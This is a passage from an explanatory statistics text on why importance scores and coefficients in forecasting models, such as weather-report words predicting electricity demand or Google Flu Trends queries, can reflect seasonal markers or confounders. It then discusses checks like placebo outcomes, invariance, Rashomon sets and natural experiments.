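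Autocorrelation can also weaken the penalty chosen by cross-validation. Doumèche and colleagues note that the usual cross-validation methods for selecting variables don't apply directly to time series. If the analyst holds back random days, neighbouring days stay in the training data, and predictors that only identify a period seem useful for forecasting. Obst and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings on data from two later years.

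### Filtering the predictors first

Tonini and colleagues first fit a short time-series model, called an ARMA model, to forecast each predictor from its own recent past. They then run the LASSO on the forecast errors, together with a few past values of the outcome. The errors have little autocorrelation, so chance correlations between them are much smaller than between the original predictors.

The table shows some of their simulation results, for 150 observations and 75 persistent predictors, ten of them relevant. The signal-to-noise ratio was 10 in the strong case and 1 in the weak case.

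| Method | Strong signal: relevant kept | Strong signal: irrelevant kept | Weak signal: relevant kept | Weak signal: irrelevant kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 87.6% | 29.5% | 57.1% | 32.3% |
| LASSO with past outcomes | 87.2% | 27.6% | 46.5% | 10.9% |
| ARMAr-LASSO | 97.2% | 5.1% | 65.6% | 4.1% |

With a strong signal, the ordinary LASSO kept about 19 of the 65 irrelevant predictors, while ARMAr-LASSO kept about three and had forecast errors about 30% smaller. ARMAr-LASSO did less well when a common factor influenced all the predictors. With a strong signal, it then kept 13.3% of the irrelevant ones, still fewer than the 31.5% the ordinary LASSO kept. Words whose use follows the seasons are closer to this harder case.

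Filtering also changes what a coefficient means. In the British weather reports, the word "january" appears every day for a month, so its filtered column would have a large positive value on New Year's Day, a large negative one on 1 February, and values near zero on most other days. Demand is low on New Year's Day because it is a public holiday, so "january" could get a negative coefficient even though January is a month of high demand.

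Some economic predictors have no fixed level to return to, but share a trend that keeps them close together. Even with unlimited data, the adaptive LASSO needs its second pass to remove the irrelevant ones. Lee and colleagues, who studied forecasts of US share returns, found that when some predictors are stable and others drift, the ordinary LASSO can't reliably both estimate the coefficients and screen out irrelevant predictors for every type, because it applies a single penalty to predictors that behave very differently.

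### When past demand takes the credit

Forecasters often include past values of the outcome, and these can make the outside influences look weak. Suppose that demand, measured from its average, falls by 1 GW per degree of temperature and also depends on a slow-moving mixture of everything else:

$$D_t = -x_t + z_t$$

Temperature $x_t$ has a variance of 36 and the mixture $z_t$ has a variance of 9, so temperature accounts for 80% of the variance in demand. If both keep 90% of their value from one day to the next, apart from new shocks, then

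$$D_{t+1} = 0.9\,D_t + \text{new shocks}$$

In a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand from today's temperature alone, temperature has a permutation importance of 58. If we add today's demand as a predictor, its importance is 73 and temperature's falls to zero. Temperature still affects demand as much as before, but today's demand already reflects today's temperature, so temperature no longer improves the forecast.

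Tonini and colleagues use the same algebra to justify their filter. The coefficient on one of the new shocks, tomorrow's temperature surprise, is −1, the full effect. In their simulations with a weak signal, an ordinary LASSO kept 57.1% of the relevant predictors. Adding past outcomes without filtering the predictors lowered that share to 46.5%.

In the Greek study, Schisa and Farnè also fitted a LASSO to standardised weekly data, with four past values of every series. The non-zero temperature coefficients were −0.18 and −0.12, and the four coefficients for past sales added up to 0.54. If temperature stayed one standard deviation higher, sales would fall, and the lower sales would then reduce later forecasts. With the other predictors unchanged, the forecast would eventually fall by 0.30/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.65 standard deviations, which is more than twice the combined length of the two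 temperature bars on a coefficient chart.

In another of their models, unexpected changes in temperature accounted for only about 6% of the variance of the forecast errors, and unexpected changes in sales for about 94%. But that model already contained a seasonal curve and past sales, so the 6% excludes the regular yearly movement of temperature. In their neural network, by contrast, temperature had the highest permutation importance and past sales had a negative score. A score for temperature means little unless we know which past values and seasonal terms the model also included.

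The weather-report models did not use past demand. If Obst and colleagues had added the previous day's demand, "january" would probably have become much less important, because that demand would usually have shown that it was winter.

### Ten Januaries

The British word ranking used 3,652 daily reports from 2006 to 2015, which cover only ten Januaries. Suppose that average January demand varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 GW, because some Januaries are colder than others, and that daily demand varies around each January's average with a standard deviation of 4 GW. If we treat the 310 January days as independent, the standard error of the January average is about 0.25 GW. The actual standard error is at least $2/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.63 GW, and even measuring demand every minute would not bring it below that.

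The effective sample size differs between features. The ten years contain over 500 Sundays but only ten Januaries, so the evidence about "sunday" is stronger than the evidence about "january". The evidence about "snow" may be the weakest of the three, since most snowy days could come from a few cold spells. If demand was unusually high during one of those spells for an unrelated reason, the forest would attribute part of the rise to "snow".

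To check whether an importance ranking depends on a particular year, one can leave out one whole year at a time, regrow the forest and compare the rankings. If "snow" drops from the top twenty when one winter is missing, its rank depended on that winter. Growing more trees or changing the random seed can't replace this check, because it only averages out the forest's own randomness.

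## Has the model found a cause, or only a marker of the season?

Leaving out one winter at a time would probably not remove "january" from the electricity rankings, because every other year has a January too. The word helps to forecast demand year after year, but only as a marker of the time of year, since a meteorologist's use of it doesn't cause people to turn up the heating. Markers and causes can have the same importance scores and LASSO coefficients, so forecasters need other evidence to tell them apart.

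### What affects what

In the electricity study, the time of year affects the weather, the daylight and the holidays, and these three affect demand. The weather and the date also affect which words appear in the reports, but the words themselves have no effect on demand.

The time of year is therefore a confounder, and "january" goes with high demand because both depend on it. "Freezing" is a little different because it describes weather that does raise demand that day.

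The false summer spikes in the forecasts of Obst and colleagues come close to an experiment on the word "January". When a June report compares a flood to one in January, it gains a winter word, but the temperature, daylight and working week don't change. The forecast jumps, but actual demand does not. If the word itself caused a rise in demand, demand would have jumped too. The spikes also show how narrowly the models tracked the season, since a single comparison pushed the forecast towards winter even though the report was dated June.

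The team's recurrent neural network represents each word as a list of 20 numbers, which it adjusts only to reduce its errors in forecasting demand. In the French version, the nearest words to "dimanche" (Sunday) include those for May, August and June. Demand is low on Sundays and in summer months for different reasons, but the network still placed the words close together. The team attributes this to the network grouping words by whether they go with higher or lower demand.

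A marker also stops working when people change how they use it. In the British test period, the forests forecast better than the neural networks, although two of the networks had done better on the validation years. The team suspect that the Met Office changed the way it wrote its reports after August 2017, which would affect about 44% of the British test days. The study doesn't give separate errors for the days before and after that date, so this remains a guess. Separate errors would make it easy to check, because the forest with four numerical predictors doesn't use the reports. If the neural networks got worse after August 2017 and that forest did not, the reports would be the likely reason.

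### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google launched a system to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu-like illness, one to two weeks before the official figures came out. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built it. They took weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches in the United States and fitted this model to each one separately:

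$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the share of searches that used that exact query, and $\text{logit}(P)$ means $\ln(P/(1-P))$. They fitted the model in each of nine regions, using 128 weeks from four flu seasons, and ranked the queries by how well they predicted held-out weeks. Then they added up the queries from the top of the ranking and found that the sum of the first 45 fit the held-out data best. Over 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

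All 45 queries were about flu, related illnesses or medicines. But 19 of the next 55, which made up 56% of that group's search volume, had nothing to do with flu. Some were about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter, and number 81 was "oscar nominations". A query had to fit all nine regions to rank high, which guards against chance matches in a single region, but basketball and the Oscars follow the same calendar in every region.

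In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer and three co-authors (2014) call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". They argue that, with 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points, the team was very likely to find queries that matched past flu seasons but had no connection to flu. They also say that the developers threw out the basketball searches ad hoc. The original article doesn't describe this and says instead that the cut-off at 45, chosen by forecast accuracy, kept those searches out.

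The cut-off still let in less obvious markers. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that, by search volume, 42% of the original queries were about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, 16% were about related diseases, such as strep throat, and 12% were about antibiotics. Only 2% contained the word "flu". People search for most of these things more in winter, whether or not much flu is going round.

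The swine flu pandemic then began in spring. The original model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the official figures before the pandemic, but only 0.29 from the end of March to the start of August 2009. The lower figure leaves out two weeks of intense media coverage, and correlations over such a short period depend heavily on which weeks are included. The size of the model's underestimate is clearer, since Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that it picked up only 3% of the spring wave's excess illness.

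Season was only part of the reason. Cook and colleagues rebuilt the estimates from single queries and found that those from "symptoms of flu" tracked the official figures throughout the pandemic, while those from "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were too low. The shortfall was clearest between August and December, a less unusual time of year for flu, so people with this flu may have searched less for complications. None of these searches causes flu, but "symptoms of flu" depends on it more directly than the others, and it was the most reliable when conditions changed.

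Santillana and co-authors (2014) point out that adding all the queries together ignores the differences between them, so the model could not shift its weight from "bronchitis" to "flu" when searches for the two diverged.

Google revised the model in September 2009, using about 160 queries, 72% of which contained the word "flu". The new version erred in the opposite direction. At the peak of the 2012–2013 season it estimated that 10.6% of visits were for flu-like illness, when the true figure was 6.1%. According to Lazer and co-authors, its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They doubt that news coverage can explain errors that lasted two years, and they suspect changes to Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms.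 As with the Met Office reports, a redesign of the source may have changed how the words related to the outcome.

A model that used official figures at least two weeks old and the usual seasonal pattern had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.23. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, blame part of the failure on the engineers' decision to leave out past official figures and estimates of seasonality. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, later corrected the estimates using a random forest whose predictors were the previous three weeks of official figures and Google estimates. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–2013, so the searches did contain information about flu. The review *Social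 media* notes that Google had stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

### Adding the calendar

One remedy is to give the model the date, so that no other predictor serves as a proxy for it. In the weather-report models, "january" would then lose most of its importance. Obst and colleagues expect the reports to be largely redundant in a model that already has weather data.

But predictors that keep their coefficients after this aren't necessarily causes. In the earlier ice cream example, sales have no effect on demand, and the temperature has a variance of 36. Suppose 27 of this is the regular yearly cycle and the other 9 comes from days that are warmer or colder than usual for the date. Adding a perfect calendar then only changes the coefficient of ice cream sales from −0.47 to −0.40 GW per tonne. The calendar removes the yearly cycle, but on an unusually warm day in May people still buy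 more ice cream and use less heating. The coefficient reaches zero only when the temperature is added to the model.

Adding too many predictors can also hide a real cause. If the analyst included readings from every electric heater in the country, temperature would lose most of its coefficient, because cold weather raises demand mainly through heaters and the model would be holding their use constant. Someone reading the chart might then conclude that cold weather hardly matters.

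Vowels tested how such structures affect importance scores in simulations with 10,000 observations. When eight independent predictors had equal effects on the outcome, linear regression, a random forest and a neural network all gave them equal importance. Vowels then simulated a more realistic structure, in which raising $X$ by one unit raises the outcome $Y$ by two, entirely through another variable, $D$. A confounder, $A$, affects $X$ directly and affects $Y$ through a variable $K$. Another predictor, $H$, is an effect of $Y$, much as the fuel burned in power stations is an effect of electricity demand.

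Vowels's equations imply these least-squares coefficients for $X$ when data are unlimited:

| Predictors in the model | Coefficient of $X$ |
|---|---|
| $X$ | 1.29 |
| $X$ and $K$ | 2.00 |
| $X$, $K$ and $D$ | 0 |
| $X$, $K$ and $H$ | 0.24 |

Only the second model gives the causal effect of $X$. The first does not adjust for confounding, the third controls for the variable through which $X$ acts, and the last includes a variable that the outcome affects. The last two would forecast best.

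In the simulation with all eight predictors, the forest gave almost all the importance to $H$ and almost none to $X$, although $X$ had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. When Vowels removed $H$, $D$ and a predictor caused by $D$, linear regression and the neural network gave $X$ high importance, but the forest's ranking remained hard to explain even for someone who knew the equations. The forest scores were impurity importance and SHAP values, so the experiment doesn't show how permutation importance would have behaved.

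Vowels recommends algorithms that try to infer causal structure from patterns of conditional independence. One of them, run on the same simulated data, recovered most of the connections but left the direction of some undecided. The simulation suited this algorithm because the relationships were linear and there were no hidden confounders. The *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) warns that it is hard to check whether the output of such methods can be trusted on real data.

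### A tennis player and the national grid

Double machine learning is a more flexible way to hold confounders constant. *News and Load*, by Yun Bai, Simon Camal and Andrea Michiorri, uses it to estimate the effect of BBC news on British electricity demand. The team collected over 80,000 news items from June 2016 to May 2021 and turned them into daily measures, such as how often a word appeared in headlines. For each measure, they used three steps:

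1. Predict demand, $Y$, from the confounders, $X$, with an ensemble of trees similar to a random forest. Call the prediction $\hat Y$.
2. Predict the news measure, $T$, from the same confounders. Call this prediction $\hat T$.
3. Regress what is left of demand on what is left of the news measure.

The last step is

$$Y - \hat Y = \tau\,(T - \hat T) + \delta$$

where $\tau$ is the estimated effect and $\delta$ is the remaining error. If a word appears more often than the confounders would predict, and demand on those days is also higher than they would predict, $\tau$ is positive.

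The trees can handle curved relationships, such as demand that rises in both cold and hot weather. But $\tau$ is a causal effect only if $X$ contains every important confounder and nothing that the news influences. In the ice cream example, the method would give −0.40 if $X$ were the calendar and zero if it also included the temperature. The equation is the same in both cases, and the analyst could not tell from the results that a confounder was missing.

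The study kept effects with a p-value below 0.05 and a size above 0.10. The table shows the signs of these effects for some of the words, in four parts of the day. A blank means the study lists no significant effect.

| Word | Position in article | 0:00–5:30 | 6:00–11:30 | 12:00–17:30 | 18:00–23:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Andy" | Title | + | + | | + |
| "sorry" | Title | | + | | + |
| "pandemic" | Description | + | − | − | − |
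| "coronavirus" | Title | | | − | |
| "coronavirus" | Description | | | + | |
| "year" | Title | + | − | − | |
| "Scotland" | Title | | | | − |
| "Scotland" | Description | | | | + |

The team take "Andy" to be the tennis player Andy Murray and list him among the words with significant causal effects. They don't say how headlines about Murray would make people use more electricity in the early hours of the morning. One possibility is that Murray was in the news most in 2016 and 2017, before a long injury, and that British demand was higher then than in later years. The benchmark model includes the day of the year but not the year, though it also includes past demand, which would remove some of this difference. The team don't test this explanation.

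The word "pandemic" appears to raise demand after midnight and lower it for the rest of the day. Part of this effect could be real, since people in lockdown may have stayed up later. But the lockdowns affected both the news and demand, so the word is at best a marker of the lockdowns. The team also say they hold the other features constant. If these include the other news words, the effect of "pandemic" is a comparison between days on which "coronavirus" was equally common, and its sign could reverse, as it did for "frost" and "freezing". This might also explain why "coronavirus" appears to lower afternoon demand when it is in titles and raise it when it is in descriptions, and why the team find no causal effect for a whole topic about Covid.

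The conclusions don't always match the estimates. News about Northern Irish politics has a positive effect in the results, but the conclusion says that this news reflects political instability "that causes a demand reduction".

The study doesn't mention any correction for multiple tests. It tested 73 news measures at 48 half-hours of the day, or 3,504 combinations. If none had any effect, about 175 would still have a p-value below 0.05. The minimum effect size removes few of these. The study's p-values for the hours after midnight imply standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.07, and with a standard error of 0.05, an effect must be about 0.10 or larger to be significant.

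The study lists every significant result for those four half-hours, and there are ten. If the team tested all 73 measures for each half-hour, we would expect about 15 by chance. That number could easily be higher or lower because neighbouring half-hours have similar demand, but ten significant results are no evidence that the news affects demand.

An earlier step has the same problem. To choose the 73 measures, the team used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. A measure passed if it helped forecast demand ($p < 0.05$) and demand did not help forecast it ($p \ge 0.05$). If 2,000 measures were all unrelated to demand, about 95 would pass by chance. The team started with over 2,000, and fewer than 100 passed.

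None of this rules out the study's claim that news improves forecasts. Adding words from headlines reduced the typical error in the final year by 3.5%, and words can improve a forecast even if they are only markers of the season.

### Removing the season from both series

Another check is to subtract the usual value for the time of year from both the predictor and the outcome, and see whether the remainders are still related. For "snow", this tests whether January days with more snow than usual also have higher demand than usual. If the relationship disappears, the word was probably only a marker of the season.

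For a linear model, this is nearly the same as adding the calendar, so it has the same weakness. Ice cream sales would pass the check with a coefficient of −0.40. The check also assumes that the analyst has estimated the seasonal pattern correctly. A smooth yearly curve would miss the sudden fall in demand at Christmas, so "christmas" would seem to reduce demand even after the adjustment. "January" is almost impossible to test this way, because every January report contains the word and removing the month leaves little variation.

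### Placebo outcomes

A placebo outcome is one that the predictor can't affect but that has the same confounders. Demand a year ago can serve as one, because today's weather report can't change it. If "january" predicts demand on the same date last year almost as well as it predicts this year's, most of its predictive value comes from the season. In the ice cream example, each extra tonne sold today would seem to reduce last year's demand by 0.35 GW, about three quarters of its apparent effect on today's demand. A forecaster who saw this would know not to read the −0.47 as an effect.

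The same idea would work for BBC news headlines. If headlines about "Andy" seem to affect demand two days before they appear, something else must explain both the headlines and the demand. The analyst would have to exclude words for events that people know about in advance, such as elections, since these could change demand before the headlines appear.

A placebo test can detect only confounders that the placebo shares. Last year's demand, for example, follows the same yearly cycle as this year's but was not affected by this week's heatwave. A predictor that fails the test is confounded, but one that passes may still be confounded by something the placebo lacks.

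### Invariance

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the idea that a model based on causes should predict equally well when conditions change, while other models may fail badly. The method needs data from several environments, such as different experiments or periods. The analyst tries every set of predictors, keeps the sets whose models work equally well in all environments, and accepts as causes only the predictors that appear in every set kept. Under the method's assumptions, there is a high probability that the true set of causes is among the sets kept.

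The result depends heavily on the choice of environments. If they are ordinary years, a model using "january" may be as stable as one using temperature, because the seasons come in the same order every year. Both sets of predictors would then survive, and since they have no predictor in common, the method would identify no causes, which is a cautious and correct answer for such data. The change at the Met Office, if it happened, would be much more useful, because it altered the words but not how people use electricity. After that change, the word model should fail while the temperature model keeps working.

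The method also assumes that whatever distinguishes the environments doesn't act directly on the outcome. The energy crisis of 2022–2023 breaks this assumption, since high prices and appeals to save power led French households and firms to use less electricity at any given temperature. A model based on temperature would forecast badly that winter, and the method could reject it even though temperature still affected demand.

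### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes a predictor for reasons unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. In the June flood comparison, this happened to the word "January". To use that comparison as evidence, we have to assume that demand was otherwise normal that day, which is not quite certain if there was a flood.

The coronation of King Charles III is a better example, because the British government added a bank holiday for it on Monday 8 May 2023, and bank holidays do affect demand. *Investigation of the Impact of Economic and Social Factors on Energy Demand* (Bai, Camal and Michiorri, 2024) used calendar software that did not include the new holiday, so its benchmark model treated the day as a normal Monday and forecast too much demand. A model that also used news had a 20% smaller error in its day-ahead forecast for the East Midlands, which the paper attributes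 to news about the coming holiday. The news was at most a marker of the holiday, since adding one date to the calendar would have supplied the same information. It may not even have been that, because the news measures also reduced the region's average error by 7.4% over the whole test period. Comparing the two models on other Mondays in May would show how much of the improvement was specific to the coronation.

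The coronation holiday is good evidence about causes because its date didn't depend on the weather or on electricity demand. Comparing that Monday with nearby ones, after allowing for temperature, gives an estimate of how a day off affects demand. The estimate rests on a single day, and it assumes that people behaved as they would on any bank holiday, which is doubtful on a coronation weekend.

France staggers its winter school break, so in some February weeks schools are closed in one part of the country and open in another. Comparing regional demand in those weeks could test whether holidays lower demand independently of the season, which the ranking of "august" above "july" could not do. The analyst would have to assume that, after adjusting for weather, demand in the regions would otherwise have moved together, and would need to check for families who travel to ski resorts in other regions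 and use heating there.

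## Does agreement between models, or with experts, confirm a reading?

Obst and colleagues had no natural experiment to test their readings against. They argued instead that the forest and the LASSO pick out much the same words, and that those words match what electricity forecasters already know. A word that only marks the season could easily pass both checks.

### The same words from two models

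Spelled out, the argument from agreement has four steps:

1. A random forest and a LASSO work in very different ways.
2. They give largely the same words high importance or large coefficients.
3. A word that stood out only because of a quirk of one method would not stand out in the other.
4. The shared words therefore matter for electricity demand.

The first three steps are mostly right, but they show only that the choice of words probably doesn't come from a quirk of one method. If "snow" ranked high in the forest only because shuffling creates snowy days in August, we would not expect it to have a large LASSO coefficient, since fitting a LASSO involves no shuffling. But the two methods share some quirks, such as a tendency to miss rare words, so a rare word's absence from both charts is not much more informative than its absence from one.

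The fourth step fails because both models learned from the same days. An analyst who has only ice cream sales could forecast demand with a forest, a LASSO and a neural network, and all three would rely on ice cream. A different algorithm trained on the data behind Google Flu Trends would also have found winter searches useful. Both models could also pick up a chance pattern, such as a word like "raw" that marks a single unusual winter, so data from another winter would be a better check than another algorithm.

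Obst and colleagues also report that the LASSO results for France were almost identical to the British ones. This is better evidence, because a coincidence in the British data is unlikely to recur in another country's reports and demand. But January is cold and dark in both countries, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the word from that of the season. In New Zealand, where demand peaks in the middle of the year, "january" would presumably have a negative coefficient because of the season, not because the word affects New Zealanders differently.

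### Did the forest choose the LASSO's words?

Some of the agreement may come from how the team chose the words. They say all the forecasting models used the 52 words selected by forest importance. But one of their forests used the full vocabulary, and they don't say which list the LASSO used.

If the LASSO could choose only from the forest's 52 words, it could not disagree with the forest much. A word that the forest ranked 53rd could not appear in the LASSO's chart, even if it would have greatly improved the LASSO's forecasts. Two lists of 20 words drawn at random from the same 52 share about eight words on average (20 × 20/52), whereas two drawn from all 1,202 British words would usually share none.

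For France, the team also drew a diagram of the overlap between the top 50 words from the forest, the LASSO and the recurrent neural network. If the LASSO and forest lists had both come from the same 52 words, they would share at least 48. The diagram would then be of little use, so the LASSO used for it probably selected from more than 52 words.

The network's list was not independent of the forest either. To study how the network represents words, the team retrained it on the forest's 300 highest-ranked words. Fifty words drawn at random from those 300 would include about eight of the forest's top 50, compared with fewer than one if drawn from the full French vocabulary of 3,312 words. A fairer test would give the forest and the LASSO the full vocabulary and fit them to different years.

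### Models that forecast equally well

Disagreement between models is also easy to misread. The ten LASSO models of house values used different variables but predicted about equally well, so none of them was the right one. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici propose studying all the models that perform nearly as well as a reference model. They call these models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

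They measure a model's reliance on a predictor as a ratio:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected error of } f \text{ after shuffling the predictor}}{\text{expected error of } f \text{ before shuffling}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the predictor, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. The analyst then chooses a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear models, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set is

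$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}$$

and model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest $MR$ in that set. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the predictor, and the analyst can drop it at little cost. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on it.

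In the ice cream example, the table covers all linear models whose mean squared error is within 10% of the lowest possible. It treats values just below 1 as 1, as the paper does.

| Predictors available | Predictor shuffled | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and ice cream sales | Temperature | 6.4 | 34 |
| Temperature and ice cream sales | Ice cream sales | 1 | 4.0 |
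| Ice cream sales only | Ice cream sales | 9.7 | 12.6 |

When both predictors are available, every good model relies heavily on temperature, while some don't use ice cream sales. An analyst whose model uses ice cream sales would learn that a good model doesn't need them. But when ice cream sales are the only available predictor, shuffling them multiplies the squared error of every good model by at least 9.7, even though ice cream has no effect on demand. Therefore, even if every good model in a class relies on a predictor, that is not evidence that the predictor is a cause.

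Correlated predictors widen the range of reliance across good models. If two thermometers always give the same reading, a good model can ignore either one, so the range for each starts at 1, which means no reliance. Coefficients of −11 and +10 on the two thermometers give the same forecasts as −1 and 0, so the range has no upper limit unless the class of models restricts the size of the coefficients.

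The method has practical limits for forecasters. Its theory assumes independent observations, which daily demand figures are not. The paper gives procedures for linear models and for a flexible family called kernel models, but leaves neural networks as an open problem. Borgonovo and colleagues warn that the method can make models extrapolate because it shuffles predictors.

A tolerance is useful even without the full calculation. The British LASSO's mean squared error was more than twice the forest's, so a 10% tolerance around the forest's error would exclude the LASSO. In France, the simple neural network's squared error was only about 8% above the recurrent network's, so these two would be a better pair to compare if the words for both had not been selected using the forest.

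### Race, sex and a secret risk score

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to assess how likely defendants are to reoffend. Its formula is secret. The program doesn't use race explicitly, but critics worry that it uses other information that stands in for race.

The researchers took data on 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and fitted models to predict each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person reoffended. They used data on 500 of the defendants to set up the class of models and the reference model, and data on the other 2,873 to measure reliance. The tolerance was 10% of the estimated error.

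| Predictors shuffled together | Reference model | Range across good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00–1.56 | 1.00–1.73 |
| Age, number of priors, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77–3.61 | 1.62–3.96 |

Some models in the class can reproduce the scores well without race or sex. Shuffling those two predictors raises a good model's squared error by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three raises it by at least 77%. The researchers conclude that race and sex play at most a modest part in the scores.

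To apply this to COMPAS, they have to assume that at least one of their good models relies on each group of predictors as much as COMPAS does. They also acknowledge that prior convictions can partly stand in for race, because arrest rates differ between racial groups in ways that may not reflect offending. Shuffling race leaves those convictions in place, so a low importance score for race doesn't show that race has little influence on COMPAS.

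### Words that experts expect

The argument from expert knowledge is similar to the argument from agreement:

1. Forecasters know that demand is high in winter and low at weekends, and that French demand drops furthest in August.
2. The forest's most important words include months, weekend days and typical winter and summer weather.
3. A model that had learned something wrong would have ranked other words highest.
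4. The model has therefore learned what drives demand.

The third step is the weak one because weather reports consist mostly of words about weather, dates and places, so almost any list of words from them will look relevant to electricity demand. Importance scores also have no sign, so experts could accept "snow" because demand is high in winter and "thunderstorms" because demand is low in summer. It is hard to think of a strongly seasonal weather word that would have surprised them.

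The team found some surprises in the recurrent network. In the British version, the words closest to "hot" included "occasionally", "wake" and "colder", all closer than "august". The team called these results mediocre and suggested that more data would probably help. That may be true, but if we treat expected words as confirmation of the reading and attribute unexpected ones to a lack of data, no result could count against it.

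### Paintings and photographs

Two experiments tested how well models can do with meaningless predictors. Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, modelled where 509 European species live, which ecologists usually do with maps of climate and terrain. They fitted one set of models to 20 such maps and another to 20 paintings, including a John Singer Sargent portrait. They laid the paintings over a map of Europe and its surroundings and treated the colours as measurements.

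The researchers scored the models with two standard measures. The first is the chance that a model rates a place with the species above a place without it. The second is the share of occupied places the model classifies correctly, plus the share of unoccupied places it classifies correctly, minus one. Most of the painting models qualified as good, and some scored higher than models using real environmental data. *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology* (Yanco, McDevitt and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the example of a land snail, for which the paintings did better when the researchers chose the test records at random.

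The paintings work as predictors because nearby places usually have similar colours and similar species. A flexible model can combine 20 patterns to approximate many different maps, and when the test records lie among the training records, it only has to interpolate between them. The review *Toward reliable habitat suitability and accessibility models* warns that such models will almost always find a link between a species and any predictor with a spatial pattern. The scores distinguished paintings from real predictors better when the test records came from separate areas.

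Testing a forecasting model on a later year is like testing on a separate area, but only for some predictors. It would reveal a problem with "raw" but not with "january", because the next year has the same seasons.

Wadoux, Samuel-Rosa and colleagues (2019), in *A note on knowledge discovery and machine learning in digital soil mapping*, ranked nonsense predictors by importance. They took real estimates of topsoil carbon content, cropped them to the shape of the ancient continent Pangaea, and predicted them from 41 pictures, mostly of soil scientists. Each picture was converted to grayscale and stretched over the map. They then trained a random forest on 500 randomly chosen points and used it to predict the carbon content at another 1,000.

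The predictions had a concordance of 0.67 with the true values, where 1 is a perfect match, and almost no average bias. Wadoux and colleagues say that real soil maps have similar accuracy. The face of Alex McBratney, a soil scientist, was the most important predictor, with an impurity importance of 21,645, and Charles Darwin's face was among the top twenty. The least important face had an importance of 4,775.

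These experiments show that a model can predict accurately and rank its predictors clearly even when the predictors are meaningless. Expert judgement can still help, because any soil scientist would reject a theory based on McBratney's face. A meaningless predictor with a sensible name is harder to catch. If the same columns had been called "rainfall" and "slope", an expert might well have found reasons for their ranking, but the study didn't test this.

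A forecaster could try something similar with the weather reports by making two importance charts. The first would use the real data. The second would use data that pairs each report with demand from a different year, on the same weekday and at the same time of year. "January" and "sunday" would probably rank high in both. If experts found the two charts equally convincing, their approval of the real one would not be evidence that the forest had learned how each day's weather affects demand.

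### When plausibility counts

Experts are good at spotting mistakes in the data. Suppose a programming error pairs every report with the previous day's demand, in both the training and test periods. The forecast errors might hardly change, because the names of the days would still predict the demand they were paired with. But "monday" would now have the large negative coefficient that belongs to "sunday", and an electricity forecaster would notice.

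A match with expert knowledge also counts as evidence if the experts wrote down their expectation first and the result could have contradicted it. Wadoux and McBratney (2021), in *Hypotheses, machine learning and soil mapping*, distinguish hypotheses that scientists form before an analysis from those they draw from the fitted model afterwards. They consider both useful, but testing the second kind will probably take further analysis and new data.

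Yanco and colleagues recommend writing down several rival hypotheses before collecting data, simulating what each would produce, and checking whether the results overlap. In their example, animals settle at random, prefer one habitat, or prefer to live near each other. A strong preference for neighbours often put as many animals in one habitat as a preference for that habitat would. Counting the animals in each habitat therefore could not separate the two explanations, though recording how closely the animals clustered might.

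The same exercise would help with "august". If French demand falls in August because of holidays, the word should be much more important than "july". If it falls only because the weather is warm, the two words should be about equally important, since the months are about equally warm. The forest's ranking supports the holiday explanation over warmth alone, but the comparison would have been a fair test only if the team had written down both predictions beforehand.

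It would still have been a fairly easy test, because a guess about which of two words ranks higher has an even chance of being right. A guess at the order of five months would be right only once in 120 times. Forecasters could test the holiday explanation more strictly by predicting, before they plot either country's chart, that the gap between "august" and "july" will be wider in France than in Britain, where fewer businesses close for August.

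## Which statistical tests can support a reading, and what do they establish?

The ranking in an importance chart can be partly due to chance, even if it matches what experts expected. Obst and colleagues plot their forest's importance scores over ten runs, but every run used the same days, so the spread between runs reflects only the randomness in training the forest. Several statistical tests account for chance in the data, but each addresses a specific hypothesis, which may not be the one a reader of the chart has in mind.

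### Shuffling the outcome

Altmann and co-authors proposed a test for forests in *Permutation importance* (2010):

1. Grow a forest on the real data and record each predictor's importance.
2. Shuffle the outcome among the observations, leave the predictors alone, grow a new forest and record the importance scores again.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Compare each predictor's real score with its scores under the shuffled outcomes.

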